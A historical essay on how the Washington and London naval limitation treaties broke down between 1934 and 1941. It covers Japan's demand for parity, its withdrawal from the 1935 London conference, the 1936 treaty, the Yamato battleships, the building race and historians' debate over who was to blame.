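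Japan also asked France and Italy to join it in giving notice, and by 5 December both had refused. A joint notice would have had the same legal effect as one from Japan alone, but it would have spread the blame. France had no need to share that blame, because Japan's notice alone would free it from the ratios. A news ticker at the Paris stock exchange reported that France might denounce the treaty independently, but the American embassy found the story baseless. According to the embassy's telegram, published by the State Department, the rumour started after two French ministers told parliamentary committees that Japan's action would give France a free hand in naval building.

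The Japanese Privy Council, a body of senior advisers to the emperor that reviewed treaty questions, approved the denunciation on 19 December. JACAR's *Resolution of Privy Council* (1934) records the vote. According to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934), the news caused great rejoicing in Japan, and naval leaders sent it by wireless to their squadrons and bases and to Yamamoto in London.

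On the same day, the British, American and Japanese delegates in London adjourned their talks. The Japanese spokesman in Tokyo wanted to fix a date for resuming them. Since mid-November the Americans had wanted to call the break a suspension without promising a definite date for resuming. The delegates agreed to meet again when Britain invited them, so the Americans got what they wanted.

Yamamoto stayed in London and made one more approach. Papers Past reported that he discussed Tokyo's reply on some technical questions with Chatfield and Craigie on 28 December. He also spoke to Standley, a fellow admiral with whom he had become friendly over games of bridge. Davis believed that Yamamoto was acting on his own initiative to find out whether the Americans might welcome a Japanese offer to extend the limits on certain classes of ship for a further period.

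Standley would not predict American policy after a denunciation, and the American delegates left for home the next day. No such offer seems to have followed. When Britain circulated proposals in August 1935, Japan replied that its position had not changed. Yamamoto's approach is still interesting because the American naval attaché in Tokyo considered him a supporter of the younger, more militant officers. He may have wanted a limited agreement, or only to find out what the Americans would build.

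On 29 December, two days before the deadline, Ambassador Saito handed Hull the formal notice. An accompanying statement explained that Japan wanted to end the ratios and to abolish or limit offensive ships, and therefore considered it "inadmissible" to let the treaty continue. Saito added that Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice together, in the friendliest spirit, and had been "constrained to act singly" because none of the others would. Japan would keep negotiating for a new agreement that was "just, fair and adequate". The statement did not mention any particular fleet or threat.

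The American delegates had advised a quiet reply. In a telegram of 28 December, Davis recommended waiting a few days because an immediate statement would seem provocative, and he warned against "tying a can on Japan" for using a legal right. But Hull published his statement the same day, because Saito was giving the press a 1,200-word statement of his own. In mild terms, Hull acknowledged that any country could choose not to renew a treaty and called the notice "a source of genuine regret".

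### Preparing for a conference without an agreement

Both treaties called for a new conference by the end of 1935, but few of the diplomats expected much from it. After Japan's reply in August, the American chargé in London thought British plans for anything more than a formal meeting had become even less realistic. Craigie told the Americans in September that he wanted to go ahead because that year was the last chance to hold a conference under the existing treaties.

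In July 1935 Monsell told the House of Commons that Britain was abandoning the limitation of navies by ratio. Hull asked whether this broke the understanding that Britain and the United States would keep each other informed. An Admiralty official replied that British policy had not changed. Britain still meant to preserve the relative strengths, but through the declared programmes it had suggested to Japan the year before.

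Britain sent out invitations on 24 October, and a month later Davis received his instructions. Roosevelt had approved them as a list of questions and answers, which is printed in the memorandum from Hull. The United States remained "unalterably opposed" to a common upper limit. The instructions also ruled out any increase in Japan's ratio. Davis could discuss small adjustments between classes of ship but had to ask Washington before committing himself to any.

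Hull and Roosevelt still treated the non-fortification clause and the ratio as parts of one bargain. The United States would renew the freeze on Pacific bases in any treaty that kept Japan's existing ratio. If a treaty dropped the ratio, Davis had to ask for further orders. A year earlier, Matsudaira had hoped to keep the freeze and drop the ratio.

Davis had more freedom with Britain. If no five-power treaty was possible, he could seek one without Japan, provided it let members build more if a country outside the treaty did. If that also failed, the American and British governments could issue parallel statements promising not to race each other. Hull wanted Davis to reach a common view with the British in response to Japan's claims, but to give "no impression of a common front". A year earlier the Americans had wanted to make their agreement with Britain plain, while Craigie had advised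 concealing it to help the moderates in Tokyo.

### Nagano's case and the withdrawal

The conference opened on 9 December 1935 in the Locarno Room of the British Foreign Office. According to TIME, Admiral Nagano declared that the delegates could discuss nothing else until they conceded naval parity to Japan. Davis proposed Roosevelt's 20 percent cut, and Nagano rejected it at once. Italy claimed parity with France, which the French were also unwilling to grant.

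The delegates spent the first week on the common upper limit. On 12 December the Americans, British, French, Italians, Australians, Canadians and South Africans responded to the Japanese plan. *Naval Conference* described the opposition as extensive, though the official communiqué did little more than list the speakers. On 17 December an American news agency reported that Nagano had rejected the 20 percent cut because people in Japan feared an American attack. Davis officially denied the report, and Nagai Matsuzō, the other chief Japanese delegate, promised to do the same. Neither side wanted the public to think the two delegations were discussing a war between their countries.

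Rumours of a non-aggression pact returned. *Naval Ratios* reported early in December that Japan might offer the United States a pledge never to go to war, on the theory that the Americans would then have no reason to oppose equal fleets. According to the State Department, Craigie raised the subject on 6 January 1936, suggesting a Pacific pact between Britain, Japan and the United States. Three days later Anthony Eden, who had become foreign secretary in December, doubted whether even an agreement to consult with Japan was wise.

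By then the Americans were pressing for a decision. On 7 January, with Roosevelt's approval, Hull asked Davis to get a clear statement of whether Japan would agree on anything else if the others refused a common upper limit. Eden also wanted an early answer. He told the Japanese that Britain was ready to discuss the limit and decide on it, which worried them. The French and Italians practically agreed to join in rejecting it.

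The Japanese now wanted to discuss other subjects before parity, reversing Nagano's December position, but the British refused. *Admiral Nagano's Difficulty* explains why the order mattered. The naval correspondent of *The Times* understood Tokyo's latest instructions as "no rupture but no concession", which apparently meant repeating the demand without forcing a vote on it. The other delegations would re-examine the demand only if Japan promised to drop it permanently should it fail. Japan could therefore no longer both maintain the demand and remain at the conference.

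In Tokyo the navy wanted to withdraw immediately, while the Foreign Ministry wanted to avoid the blame for a complete break. Grew thought they disagreed about tactics, not aims. On 13 January the foreign minister told Grew that he had won the argument with the navy, but he had gained little. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, Tokyo had instructed its delegates the day before to present the common upper limit once more and to leave if the others rejected it. Nagai told the Americans that Japan wanted to leave in the friendliest possible spirit.

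Nagano presented the plan for the last time on 15 January. The other delegations stated their objections, the committee adjourned, and the Japanese announced that they were withdrawing. *Naval Limitation* reported that the next day Monsell read out the Japanese letter, which said that Japan could "no longer usefully participate". The remaining delegates then went back to work. Washington had already decided not to object if Japan wished to leave observers behind.

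### Who was to blame

In *Japan Withdraws*, the Japanese spokesman denied that Japan's attitude had caused the breakdown. He blamed the other delegations' "adamant opposition" to a common upper limit and their refusal to concede equality. The Japanese delegation also said that it was "far from entertaining the slightest wish" to begin an arms race.

People close to the conference blamed Japan's instructions, which they thought too narrow for a negotiation. According to the Evening Post's *Japan's Withdrawal* (1936), they pointed out that the delegates had discussed Japan's plan at five of the main committee's ten meetings and had discussed little else at a meeting of the heads of delegations. They also regretted that Japan would not stay to discuss exchanges of information and limits on the size and guns of ships, neither of which required it to accept a ratio.

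That complaint was justified, but the American instructions were narrow too. In his final speech Davis said that the United States had been willing to consider any evidence that the existing relative strengths were unfair. But his instructions barred him from accepting a treaty that raised Japan's ratio, however good the evidence was. Nagano was therefore right that the Americans would not have changed their position on the main question, and more time in committee would not have helped. Japan had announced in 1934, before hearing what the others might offer, that it would end the treaty.

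Relief was the more common reaction in London, since Nagano had long tried the other delegates' patience. American officials disagreed about what the withdrawal meant. Senator Key Pittman, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, reportedly said that Japan had left to start a naval race and that further efforts at limitation were futile. Davis disagreed in a telegram of 16 January, and the head of the State Department's Far Eastern division disputed Davis's view in a memorandum the same day. In February the American ambassador in Rome sent home an indirect report from the Japanese ambassador there. According to the State Department's summary, the senior admiral at a council of state in Tokyo had argued for leaving the conference but had given assurances that Japan did not intend to build in competition with the British or American navies.

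## The last naval treaty and the building race, 1936–1941

The delegates who stayed in London after Japan left in January 1936 did not try to save the limits on fleet size. About a week later, Admiral Chatfield told Admiral Standley that "Quantitative limitation is gone forever", as Davis reported to Washington. Few people outside the conference seemed alarmed. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes the Washington Post as finding "no cause for excitement" and the Los Angeles Times as writing "So now for a naval race!" British and American leaders were confident that they could win a naval race.

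### A treaty without totals

On 25 March 1936 the United States, France and most of the British Empire signed a treaty that limited the size of warships but not their number. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, kept the 35,000-ton limit on capital ships and reduced their largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14. Aircraft carriers could not exceed 23,000 tons, or submarines 2,000. The parties also agreed to build no heavy cruisers, and no light cruisers above 8,000 tons, before 1943. Davis noted that this last promise was in effect the treaty's only limit on numbers.

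Each party also had to send the others its building programme early in the year and, at least four months before laying a keel, the ship's displacement, dimensions, speed and guns. A battleship took about four years to build, so a rival that began its own ship on receiving these details would be only a few months behind.

The treaty was to run until the end of 1942, but the negotiators had to allow for Japan, which was free to build anything. They included several escalator clauses:

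- Under Article 4, the gun limit would go back to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937.
- Under Article 6, a party could resume building large cruisers if another country's cruiser construction threatened its security.
- Article 24 let a party at war suspend any or all of its obligations.
- Article 25 applied if a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship above the limits. A party could then exceed the limits too, after giving its reasons and consulting the others for three months.
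- Article 26 covered any other change of circumstances, but released a party only from its announced building programme for that year.

Article 26 did not count another member's permitted construction as a change of circumstances. If Britain had built twenty battleships of 35,000 tons, the United States would have had no grounds for complaint, but it could have built twenty of its own.

The gun clause was a compromise. Chatfield wanted 14 inches because Britain planned to lay down two fast battleships early in 1937 and could not fit both high speed and 16-inch guns into 35,000 tons. Standley preferred 16-inch guns and thought the American public would not accept smaller ones while Japan was free to choose. Chatfield argued that starting from 14 inches would put more moral pressure on Japan and otherwise lead to the same result.

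In May, Davis told the Senate committee that the absence of total limits was "regrettable but unavoidable". He thought the new treaty might last longer than the old ones because it was less rigid. It lasted until war began in Europe in September 1939.

### The last weeks of the old limits

The Washington treaty ended for all five parties on 31 December 1936, along with the 1930 limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The ban on new battleships, which had lasted since 1922, ended too, and British yards laid down *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* the next day. The non-fortification clause also lapsed, so the United States could fortify Guam and the Philippines. But Congress refused in 1939 to pay for harbour works at Guam, so Japan kept much of the clause's benefit for several years after it lapsed.

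The 1930 treaty required the three navies to be within their limits on its last day, so they would have had to scrap surplus old ships just before they became free to keep them. To avoid this, they used Article 21, the treaty's escalator clause. Britain did so first, announcing in July 1936 that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit. The United States replied that it would "very reluctantly" do the same, and Japan that it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines, according to the New Zealand Herald's *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936).

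Japan wanted to keep 15,598 tons of old submarines, which would put it 30 percent above its submarine limit. The Americans objected to its using an increase in destroyers to justify more submarines, but Bingham reported that Craigie was not very alarmed (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). The dispute was more about procedure than ships. In December the State Department gave a Japanese diplomat a statement accepting that Japan was the sole judge of whether its security required the submarines, provided that it invoked Article 21 itself (*Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*). Japan formally did so on 28 December, according to the Evening Post's *ESCALATOR CLAUSE* (1936).

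Britain also decided to keep five old cruisers, which it planned to rearm as anti-aircraft ships. Sir Samuel Hoare, who had succeeded Monsell at the Admiralty, told Parliament that this was "obviously not a moment" to scrap serviceable ships, and thanked the American and Japanese governments for their helpful attitude (Hansard (1936), the parliamentary record). Japan responded by keeping one small cruiser, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*, and Saito informed Washington. All three governments were still following the treaty's rules in its last fortnight, although its limits would no longer bind them in January.

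Admiral Nagano, who had led the Japanese walkout and was now navy minister, said at the new year that Japan was free of an unjust restriction and could replenish its defences (Evening Post's *NAVAL FREEDOM* (1937)).

### The Yamato class

Japan had been designing its next battleships for more than two years by then. *Yamato class genesis* (2018), a design history on a warship enthusiast's site, traces the idea for them to a 62,000-ton ship that the naval architect Hiraga Yuzuru sketched in September 1929, before the first London treaty. Work on guns of 46 and 51 centimetres (about 18 and 20 inches) began in April 1934. In July another designer, Ezaki Iwakichi, drew up designs for ships of 50,000 and 67,000 tons. In October the Naval General Staff formally ordered a design with at least eight 46-centimetre guns, a speed of 30 knots and armour that could resist shells from guns of the same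 size.

Yamamoto was in London that same month, proposing to abolish or severely limit battleships. The two policies were technically compatible, since the treaties barred Japan from laying down a battleship before 1937 but not from designing one, and the navy could cancel a design. But the design order shows that the staff was preparing for the end of the treaty before it knew how the other powers would respond.

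The navy meant these ships to make up in power for their smaller number. American battleships had to fit through the locks of the Panama Canal, which limited their beam to about 33 metres. Japanese designers worked out the most powerful ship the Americans could build within that limit and set out to surpass it. They expected the United States to use 16-inch guns and chose 18-inch ones. According to Navypedia, they considered 24 designs in 1934 and 1935, settled the main features by October 1935, two months before the London conference opened, and finished the design in March 1937.

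Workers at the Kure naval arsenal began building *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, according to History Skills' *The Yamato battleship*. Work on a second ship, *Musashi*, began at Nagasaki in March 1938. Each displaced more than 60,000 tons by the treaties' method of measurement, at least 70 percent above the old limit. *Yamato* joined the fleet in December 1941, a week after the attack on Pearl Harbor, too late to affect the naval balance on which Japan had based its decision to fight.

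The navy hid the ships' size even in its own paperwork, officially labelling the 46-centimetre guns as 40-centimetre ones. According to NavWeaps, an intercepted message about "special type 40 cm" ammunition helped persuade American intelligence as late as October 1943 that the ships carried 16-inch guns. Yet in December 1936 the British ambassador in Tokyo had told Grew in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns, and foreign naval attachés there thought it might build battleships of 50,000 tons.

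### Japan's refusals and the 45,000-ton limit

In January 1937 Britain asked Japan to accept the 14-inch gun limit. The British planned to point out that the United States, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had agreed to it, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Japan would be the only country to object. According to *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (Hull, 1937), Japan replied that it opposed limiting the quality of ships without limiting their quantity. Anthony Eden told Parliament that Japan had formally refused on 27 March (Hansard, 1937). One member suggested that the 1936 treaty was now practically worthless, but Eden disagreed.

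Five days later the limit reverted to 16 inches. The Americans made one more attempt in June, when they had to choose guns for two new battleships. According to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, they asked all the Washington treaty powers whether they would keep to 14 inches anyway. Japan refused again, and the United States chose 16-inch guns. Britain, which had done most to promote the lower limit, kept 14-inch guns for its new ships because changing them would have caused a long delay.

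Japan's reason was consistent with what Matsudaira had told Simon in 1934. If all battleships had to be roughly the same, the country that could afford the most would win, so a limit on guns alone would take away Japan's best means of compensating for having fewer ships. Japan reasoned similarly about secrecy. Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH* reported its naval circles as saying in 1938 that secrecy was "indispensable to a country with inferior naval strength". Nagano had given a different reason in December 1936, objecting that the treaty did not make each party disclose its entire defence plan. He also feared that publishing Japan's future plans would drag it into a competition it could not afford.

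Early in 1938 the British, French and American governments heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, according to *Time*. On 5 February they asked Japan for information and assurances. Japan declined on 12 February, but offered to discuss disarmament if the talks put total limits first. In its reply, summarised in Papers Past's *NAVAL BUILDING*, Japan complained that there was "no logical reasoning" in assuming that a country had oversized ships because it would not describe them. This objection was logically fair, but *Yamato* had been under construction for three months and was at least 14,000 tons larger than the reports suggested.

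The Americans had decided to build bigger ships but were unsure of their legal grounds. Article 25 applied only if a country outside the treaty had built or authorised an oversized ship. On 8 March Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one. He preferred Article 26, arguing that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. But as worded, that article covered only changes to a year's building programme, so he would have had to stretch it to cover ship size.

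Hull gave way later in March and proposed a justification under Article 25. He suggested that Japan's silence left the other governments "no alternative" but to accept the reports (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). Britain used much the same wording in its official note. The inference happened to be correct, but governments could have drawn it just as easily about a secretive navy whose ships were within the limits. The treaty provided no means of checking a non-member's ships, so refusing to answer had nearly the same consequences as breaking the limit.

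The two governments then disagreed about how large the new battleships could be. Hull told the embassy that the United States had "no intention whatsoever" of accepting any upper limit during the life of the treaty. Britain had European navies to consider and preferred 42,000 tons, according to a New York Times report in the Auckland Star. On 30 June they signed a protocol with France that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, by then the head of the Admiralty, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached" (Hansard (1938)). He promised that Britain would not exceed 40,000 tons for the present and hoped the other European navies would do the same.

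Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain that day, and Italy joined the three-power protocol in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Japan's secrecy in the Pacific had thus allowed Germany and Italy to build larger battleships under their agreements with Britain. The new limit was still more than 15,000 tons below the displacement of the Japanese ships that had prompted it.

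### The building programmes

The table shows the main programmes. Authorised ships took time to build, and most of the American ships in the last row could not be ready before 1943.

| Date | Country | Programme | Approximate tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1936 | Britain | Ten battleships, to be laid down by 1940–41 | 350,000 |
| 1937 | Japan | Third replenishment programme, including *Yamato*, *Musashi* and two large carriers | 270,000 |
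| May 1938 | United States | Second Vinson Act | 265,000 |
| 1939 | Japan | Fourth programme, including two more ships of the Yamato class | 320,000 |
| June 1940 | United States | Third Vinson Act | 167,000 |
| July 1940 | United States | Two-Ocean Navy Act | 1,325,000 |

Britain was rearming mainly against Germany and Italy. It formally adopted a schedule of ten new battleships in the month Japan left the conference, according to the Navy General Board, a naval-history site, and later added an eleventh. At 35,000 tons each, the first ten would have outweighed the whole battle fleet that the Washington treaty allowed Japan. Chatfield told the Americans in January 1936 that Britain would build 25 or more cruisers in the next five or six years. The Americans calculated that Britain would then have at least seventy cruisers if it kept its old ones. The Admiralty had asked for seventy in 1934.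 Once war began, Britain needed its yards for smaller ships and repairs, and only five of the new battleships were in service by the end of 1942.

The Vinson–Trammell Act of 1934 had authorised an American fleet of treaty size, and the Act of May 1938 enlarged it by about a fifth. To justify a larger fleet of new ships, Congress started from the 1930 limits plus the increases that Britain and Japan had triggered in the treaty's last months by keeping surplus old ships. The starting figure for submarines was 68,298 tons, which is the 1930 limit of 52,700 plus the 15,598 tons that Japan had insisted on keeping. For destroyers, it was the 1930 limit plus the 40,000 tons that Britain had kept.

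Congress passed the much larger Act of July 1940 a few weeks after Germany defeated France, when Americans feared they might have to face Germany in the Atlantic and Japan in the Pacific without British help. The Act authorised 1,325,000 tons of new warships, more than the whole fleet the treaties had allowed the United States and 74 percent more than they had allowed Japan. The three American acts of 1938 and 1940 together authorised almost 1.76 million tons. Japan's plans of 1937 and 1939 came to about 590,000 tons, or 34 percent as much, whereas the treaties had allowed Japan 64 percent of the American total.

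### The forecast for 1943 and 1944

Japan's position was nevertheless unusually good at the end of 1941. Its fleet had about 70 percent of American tonnage, the ratio its planners had long wanted. Japan had finished most of the ships in its 1937 plan, while the United States was still building most of its own.

Japanese naval planners expected the ratio of their fleet to the American fleet to fall to about 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Under Lanchester's square law, Japan's fighting strength would fall even faster, from 49 percent of the American level to 25 percent in 1943 and 9 percent in 1944. The navy's plan to wear down an approaching American fleet had some chance of working with seven Japanese ships for every ten American ones, but very little with only three.

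The United States had also divided its fleet, as Britain had long been forced to do. In December 1941 it had seventeen battleships, eight in the Atlantic because of the war with Germany and nine in the Pacific. Japan had ten, including *Hiei*, which it had rearmed after the treaties ended. The Pacific balance was therefore better for Japan than the overall ratio, but both would worsen as new American ships arrived.

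These figures gave the navy a reason to fight soon if it was going to fight at all. Nagano, who had become chief of the Naval General Staff in April 1941, told other Japanese leaders that September that Japan had a chance of winning at that point but that the chance would shrink with time. The forecast was only part of the reason Japan went to war. Japan was already fighting in China, and after it moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States, Britain and the Dutch cut off most of its oil. The navy had fuel for roughly two years at most. The oil shortage and American shipbuilding left Japan about the same amount of time to act, and both made another year of negotiation look dangerous to Nagano.

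### Grew's forecast

In his despatch of 27 December 1934, two days before Japan gave notice, Ambassador Grew predicted that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments". He expected it to make new proposals within two years and to seek a compromise once the United States had built up to its treaty limits. His prediction rested largely on Japan's finances. The army and navy were already taking about 47 percent of the national budget, and he could not see how Japan could afford to keep up with Britain and the United States.

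Grew was right that Japan could not keep up, and partly right about how the Japanese navy saw its position. The navy put much of its effort into a few very large ships instead of trying to match the American fleet ship for ship. It tried to keep these ships secret so that the Americans would not respond until it was too late. The building plan looked affordable at first. In his telegram of December 1936, Grew estimated that the new programme would cost about 130 million yen in its first year, about 6 percent of the whole 1935–36 budget.

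Grew mistakenly treated the budget as a fixed limit. In February 1936, rebel army officers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who had tried hardest to restrain military spending. Full-scale war with China began in July 1937, and the military's share of central government spending rose to roughly 70 percent that year. Grew's forecast did not account for the danger, although the same despatch described plots to assassinate ministers and warned that the armed forces could override the government and commit what might amount to "national hara-kiri".

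The predicted compromise did not come either. Japan continued to offer talks about total limits but kept its demand for equality. It attacked while the largest American programme was still mostly unfinished, partly to act before those ships were ready. Grew had quoted a warning about this in his own despatch, from General Douglas MacArthur, the army chief of staff. MacArthur had said that strong forces helped statesmen keep the peace, but that rushing to build them when a crisis was already close "simply provokes attack".

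## Did the refusal bring down the treaties?

On 7 September 1934 the Japanese government decided to end the Washington treaty, more than a month before its delegates presented the common upper limit in London. Nobody had yet refused the proposal, so a refusal cannot have caused Japan's notice of termination, unless Tokyo was acting on one it expected. The refusal may still explain why no new limits on fleet size replaced the old ones, because from October onwards Japan would sign only on the basis of equality. Historians have mostly attributed the collapse to earlier causes, but they disagree about which ones.

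### From a higher ratio to no ratio

As late as December 1932, Japan was willing to sign a treaty that set ratios. Hall records that Japan proposed 11:8 in battleships and 12:10 in heavy cruisers (about 73 and 83 percent) at the Geneva disarmament conference, with equality in other classes. A year later Admiral Katō Kanji wrote in the Japanese press that equality of armaments was "the prerogative of every independent nation". Another senior admiral told the American naval attaché that Japan would demand parity at the 1935 conference, and added, "If our demand is rejected, we shall return home". Any explanation of the collapse has to account for this change from accepting ratios to demanding parity.

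Wounded pride does not explain the collapse of the ratios very well. Hall calls the 5:3 ratio "a disastrous mistake", partly because it offended the Japanese and isolated the pro-Western leaders who had accepted it. There is plenty of evidence of Japanese resentment. Captain Shimomura warned the Americans in 1934 that no delegate who signed for the existing ratio could return to live in Japan. But the ratio had ranked Japan third since 1922, and a government that found every ratio insulting is unlikely to have proposed one at Geneva.

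The navy also tried to shape public opinion. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London treaty and the invasion of Manchuria, and tried to regain it from the middle of 1933. Its demand hardened in those months. Pride made the demand popular and very hard to withdraw, but it does not explain the timing.

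Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, focuses on the officers themselves. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993), he used Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition to arms limitation during the 1920s, especially on the Naval General Staff. This opposition predated both the invasion of Manchuria and Roosevelt's shipbuilding. In Asada's account, the treaties' opponents lacked only power until 1932 and 1933, when Prince Fushimi and Admiral Ōsumi took charge. This account closely fits the change of policy after Geneva.

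In *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974), Stephen Pelz dates the start of the naval race to the failure of the London conference. Roger Dingman, who draws on Pelz in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, writes that Katō's faction ignored warnings from diplomats and generals that it would provoke foreign hostility and an arms race.

Fatton (2017) is less critical of the admirals in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*. Fatton argues that leaving was rational for the navy as an institution, since its duty was to oppose a treaty that endangered the country. Fatton instead blames a political system, flawed since the early Meiji era of the late nineteenth century, that let the navy impose its view on the government. In a book on the same subject, Fatton adds that the navy persuaded policymakers that the United States was inherently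 hostile. This helps to explain why a cabinet under Okada, who had worked for the 1930 treaty, gave way, which an account based on faction leaves unexplained.

Other writers blame the breakdown of the political settlement in East Asia. Andrade concludes that the more fundamental the tensions between countries, the less likely they are to disarm. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, warned in February 1932 that the Washington treaties depended on one another and that breaking the one on China put the naval limits at risk. Some Japanese leaders also linked the China and naval treaties. According to Time's *Japan Araki on His Own*, General Araki, the war minister, called for a conference in 1935 to revise the Nine-Power Treaty on China and lay the basis for a new naval treaty, which he hinted should give Japan parity.

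Naval limits remained possible after Japan's army attacked in Manchuria. Japan made its Geneva proposal fifteen months after the attack, and Britain and the United States were still offering to renew the limits in 1935. But the invasion made the Americans much less willing to increase Japan's share, and it gave the Japanese navy a stronger reason to want a larger one.

American shipbuilding fits the timing better. At the end of 1933, by Hall's figures, Japan was only 600 tons below its limit under the London treaty and the United States was 157,280 tons below. If those figures cover the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the treaty limited in 1930, the Americans had 368,920 tons and the Japanese 366,450. The two navies were then nearly equal in these classes, but the 32 ships that Roosevelt had ordered in June 1933 were about to put the Americans ahead. The Japanese navy therefore had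 a practical reason to ask for equality instead of 70 percent.

Ōsumi spoke of ending the treaties before Roosevelt signed the larger programme of March 1934. On 27 January, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Parity Demanded* (1934), he told the Japanese parliament that the government would give notice within the year and that defence required parity. The 1933 ships could have prompted this, but the purge of the Treaty Faction and Japan's departure from the League of Nations happened the same year, and the dates alone cannot separate their effects. Asada's evidence of older opposition suggests that American building did not create the Fleet Faction's case but strengthened it and made it urgent.

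Dingman puts part of the blame on Britain and the United States. In 1930 Hoover sent the secretaries of state and of the navy to London, and MacDonald led the British delegation himself. In 1935 Roosevelt sent a diplomat and an admiral, and Stanley Baldwin, by then prime minister, took no part. Both governments had other plans if the conference failed. They also had less reason to save money. In the 1920s politicians thought cutting naval budgets would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they had seen government spending, even on warships, revive their economies.

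Hall is more critical of Washington, where officials preferred losing the treaties to accepting worse terms because they were sure they could outbuild Japan. Stanley Hornbeck, the head of the State Department's Far Eastern division, wrote in March 1934 that the United States could view the cancellation of the conference "with equanimity". The British were divided. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, argued that Britain could not afford a fleet to face Japan while also rearming against Germany, and he wanted an understanding with Tokyo. The Admiralty wanted more ships and closer ties with the Americans.

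Lord Lothian, a former junior minister, thought that a joint British and American threat would have worked. In September 1934 he proposed that the two countries promise to build two ships for every one Japan built, but he found Roosevelt unreceptive. Eugene Dooman, a State Department specialist on Japan, had feared that a common front would only make Japan refuse to negotiate. He was probably right about the Japanese navy of 1934, which had already decided to risk a naval race.

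### Accepting parity

Even if the three governments had agreed on a replacement treaty, it could not have lasted long after 1939. Britain's war with Germany ended the 1936 treaty that September, and after France fell, Congress authorised more new tonnage in a single act than the highest ceiling anyone had discussed in 1934. A compromise could still have kept limits in place for three or four more years, a long time in a naval race.

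Full parity would have had support in Tokyo, at least from the navy, and almost none in Washington. Hornbeck saw no reason to discuss any agreement that made Japan relatively stronger. A treaty also needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Roosevelt had ruled out submitting one that enlarged the world's navies. London was more flexible than its public statements suggested. According to Hall, British ministers could accept a common upper limit in theory, as a symbol of equal status, provided that Japan agreed to building programmes that kept its navy well below the limit.

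Japan would have had to build 438,650 tons to reach the British level. It was able to order more than that, about 590,000 tons, under its 1937 and 1939 plans, but on a war budget that no peacetime finance minister would have approved. Without such a budget, Japan would have had the right to an equal fleet but stayed near its old ratio as the Americans built up to their limits in the early 1940s.

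A low common ceiling would have given Japan parity at once, but Britain could not have kept to it for long. By 1936 Britain was planning ten new battleships against Germany and Italy, and a ceiling at Japan's level would have limited its whole battle fleet to nine old ones. Accepting parity would probably have kept Japan in a treaty, but Britain would probably have had to leave it within a few years.

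### Raising Japan to 70 percent

Japan would have gained little tonnage from a rise to 70 percent, considering how long the quarrel lasted. Seventy percent of the American treaty tonnage was 830,340 tons, which would have given Japan another 67,290 tons, a little less than the tonnage of two battleships. If its ratio had risen to 70 percent only in battleships, carriers and heavy cruisers, and its allowance in the other classes had stayed the same, it would have gained 83,600 tons. Japan could have paid for either increase, since its 1937 plan alone was more than three times as large.

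By the autumn of 1934, Tokyo would probably have turned down a 70 percent ratio. The Auckland Star reported that Japan's delegation denied the November rumours of a 5:4:4 ratio, which would have put Japan level with the United States, and said that Japan opposed the ratio system "whatever its form". Admirals such as Nomura and Kobayashi might have accepted 70 percent, but they were not making the decision.

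The British government was prepared to let Japan's ratio rise, though slowly. In late November a cabinet committee adopted Chamberlain's "sloping line" plan, under which Japan would stay close to its existing ratio until 1942 and could then close the gap much faster. The delay mattered because at 70 percent of Britain's fifteen battleships, Japan would have had ten or eleven. If Britain had kept five in Europe, it could have sent only ten against them.

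Washington would have refused even this. The Senate had approved the London treaty by 58 votes to 9 in 1930, when relations with Japan were good, but some senators disliked giving Japan 70 percent in cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Andrade describes a proposed reservation declaring 70 percent a temporary expedient and 60 percent the true measure of equality between the two navies. Another would have treated the concession as cancelling the freeze on Pacific bases. By 1934 Japan was in Manchuria and threatening to leave the treaty, and a president asking for 70 percent in battleships would have found the Senate much harder to persuade.

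The best time for this concession was the 1930 London conference, when Hamaguchi's cabinet was asking for 70 percent. Another 42,900 tons of heavy cruisers and submarines would have met its whole demand, and the disputed heavy cruiser tonnage was less than two ships' worth. Katō would have lost his best argument against the treaty, and the Treaty Faction would have had a success to defend.

The Fleet Faction might well have demanded more in 1935, given how long it had opposed limitation of any kind. The army would have gone into Manchuria whatever the navy had received. But of the three settlements, a higher ratio in 1930 had the best chance of changing who governed the Japanese navy, and the Americans would have given up very little by agreeing to it.

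### Equality in words

The British formula of November 1934 came closest to terms Washington could have signed. It combined equal rights in the preamble with an agreed building programme for each navy, which would have kept the fleets in roughly their existing proportions. Hull objected mainly to negotiating a new treaty under threat, and he might have dropped the objection if Japan had accepted the formula first.

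Japan did not accept the British compromise. Matsudaira told Simon his government could not agree to "nominal equality combined with a binding obligation to preserve existing ratios". The sloping line partly met this objection, because the declared programmes would no longer have bound anyone and Japan's navy could have grown after 1942. Matsudaira and Yamamoto discussed the details in December but stressed that they had no instructions to do so. Hall believes the Japanese wanted only to buy time and avoid bad feeling before they gave notice, and calls the whole British search for a compromise "the pursuit of a mirage".

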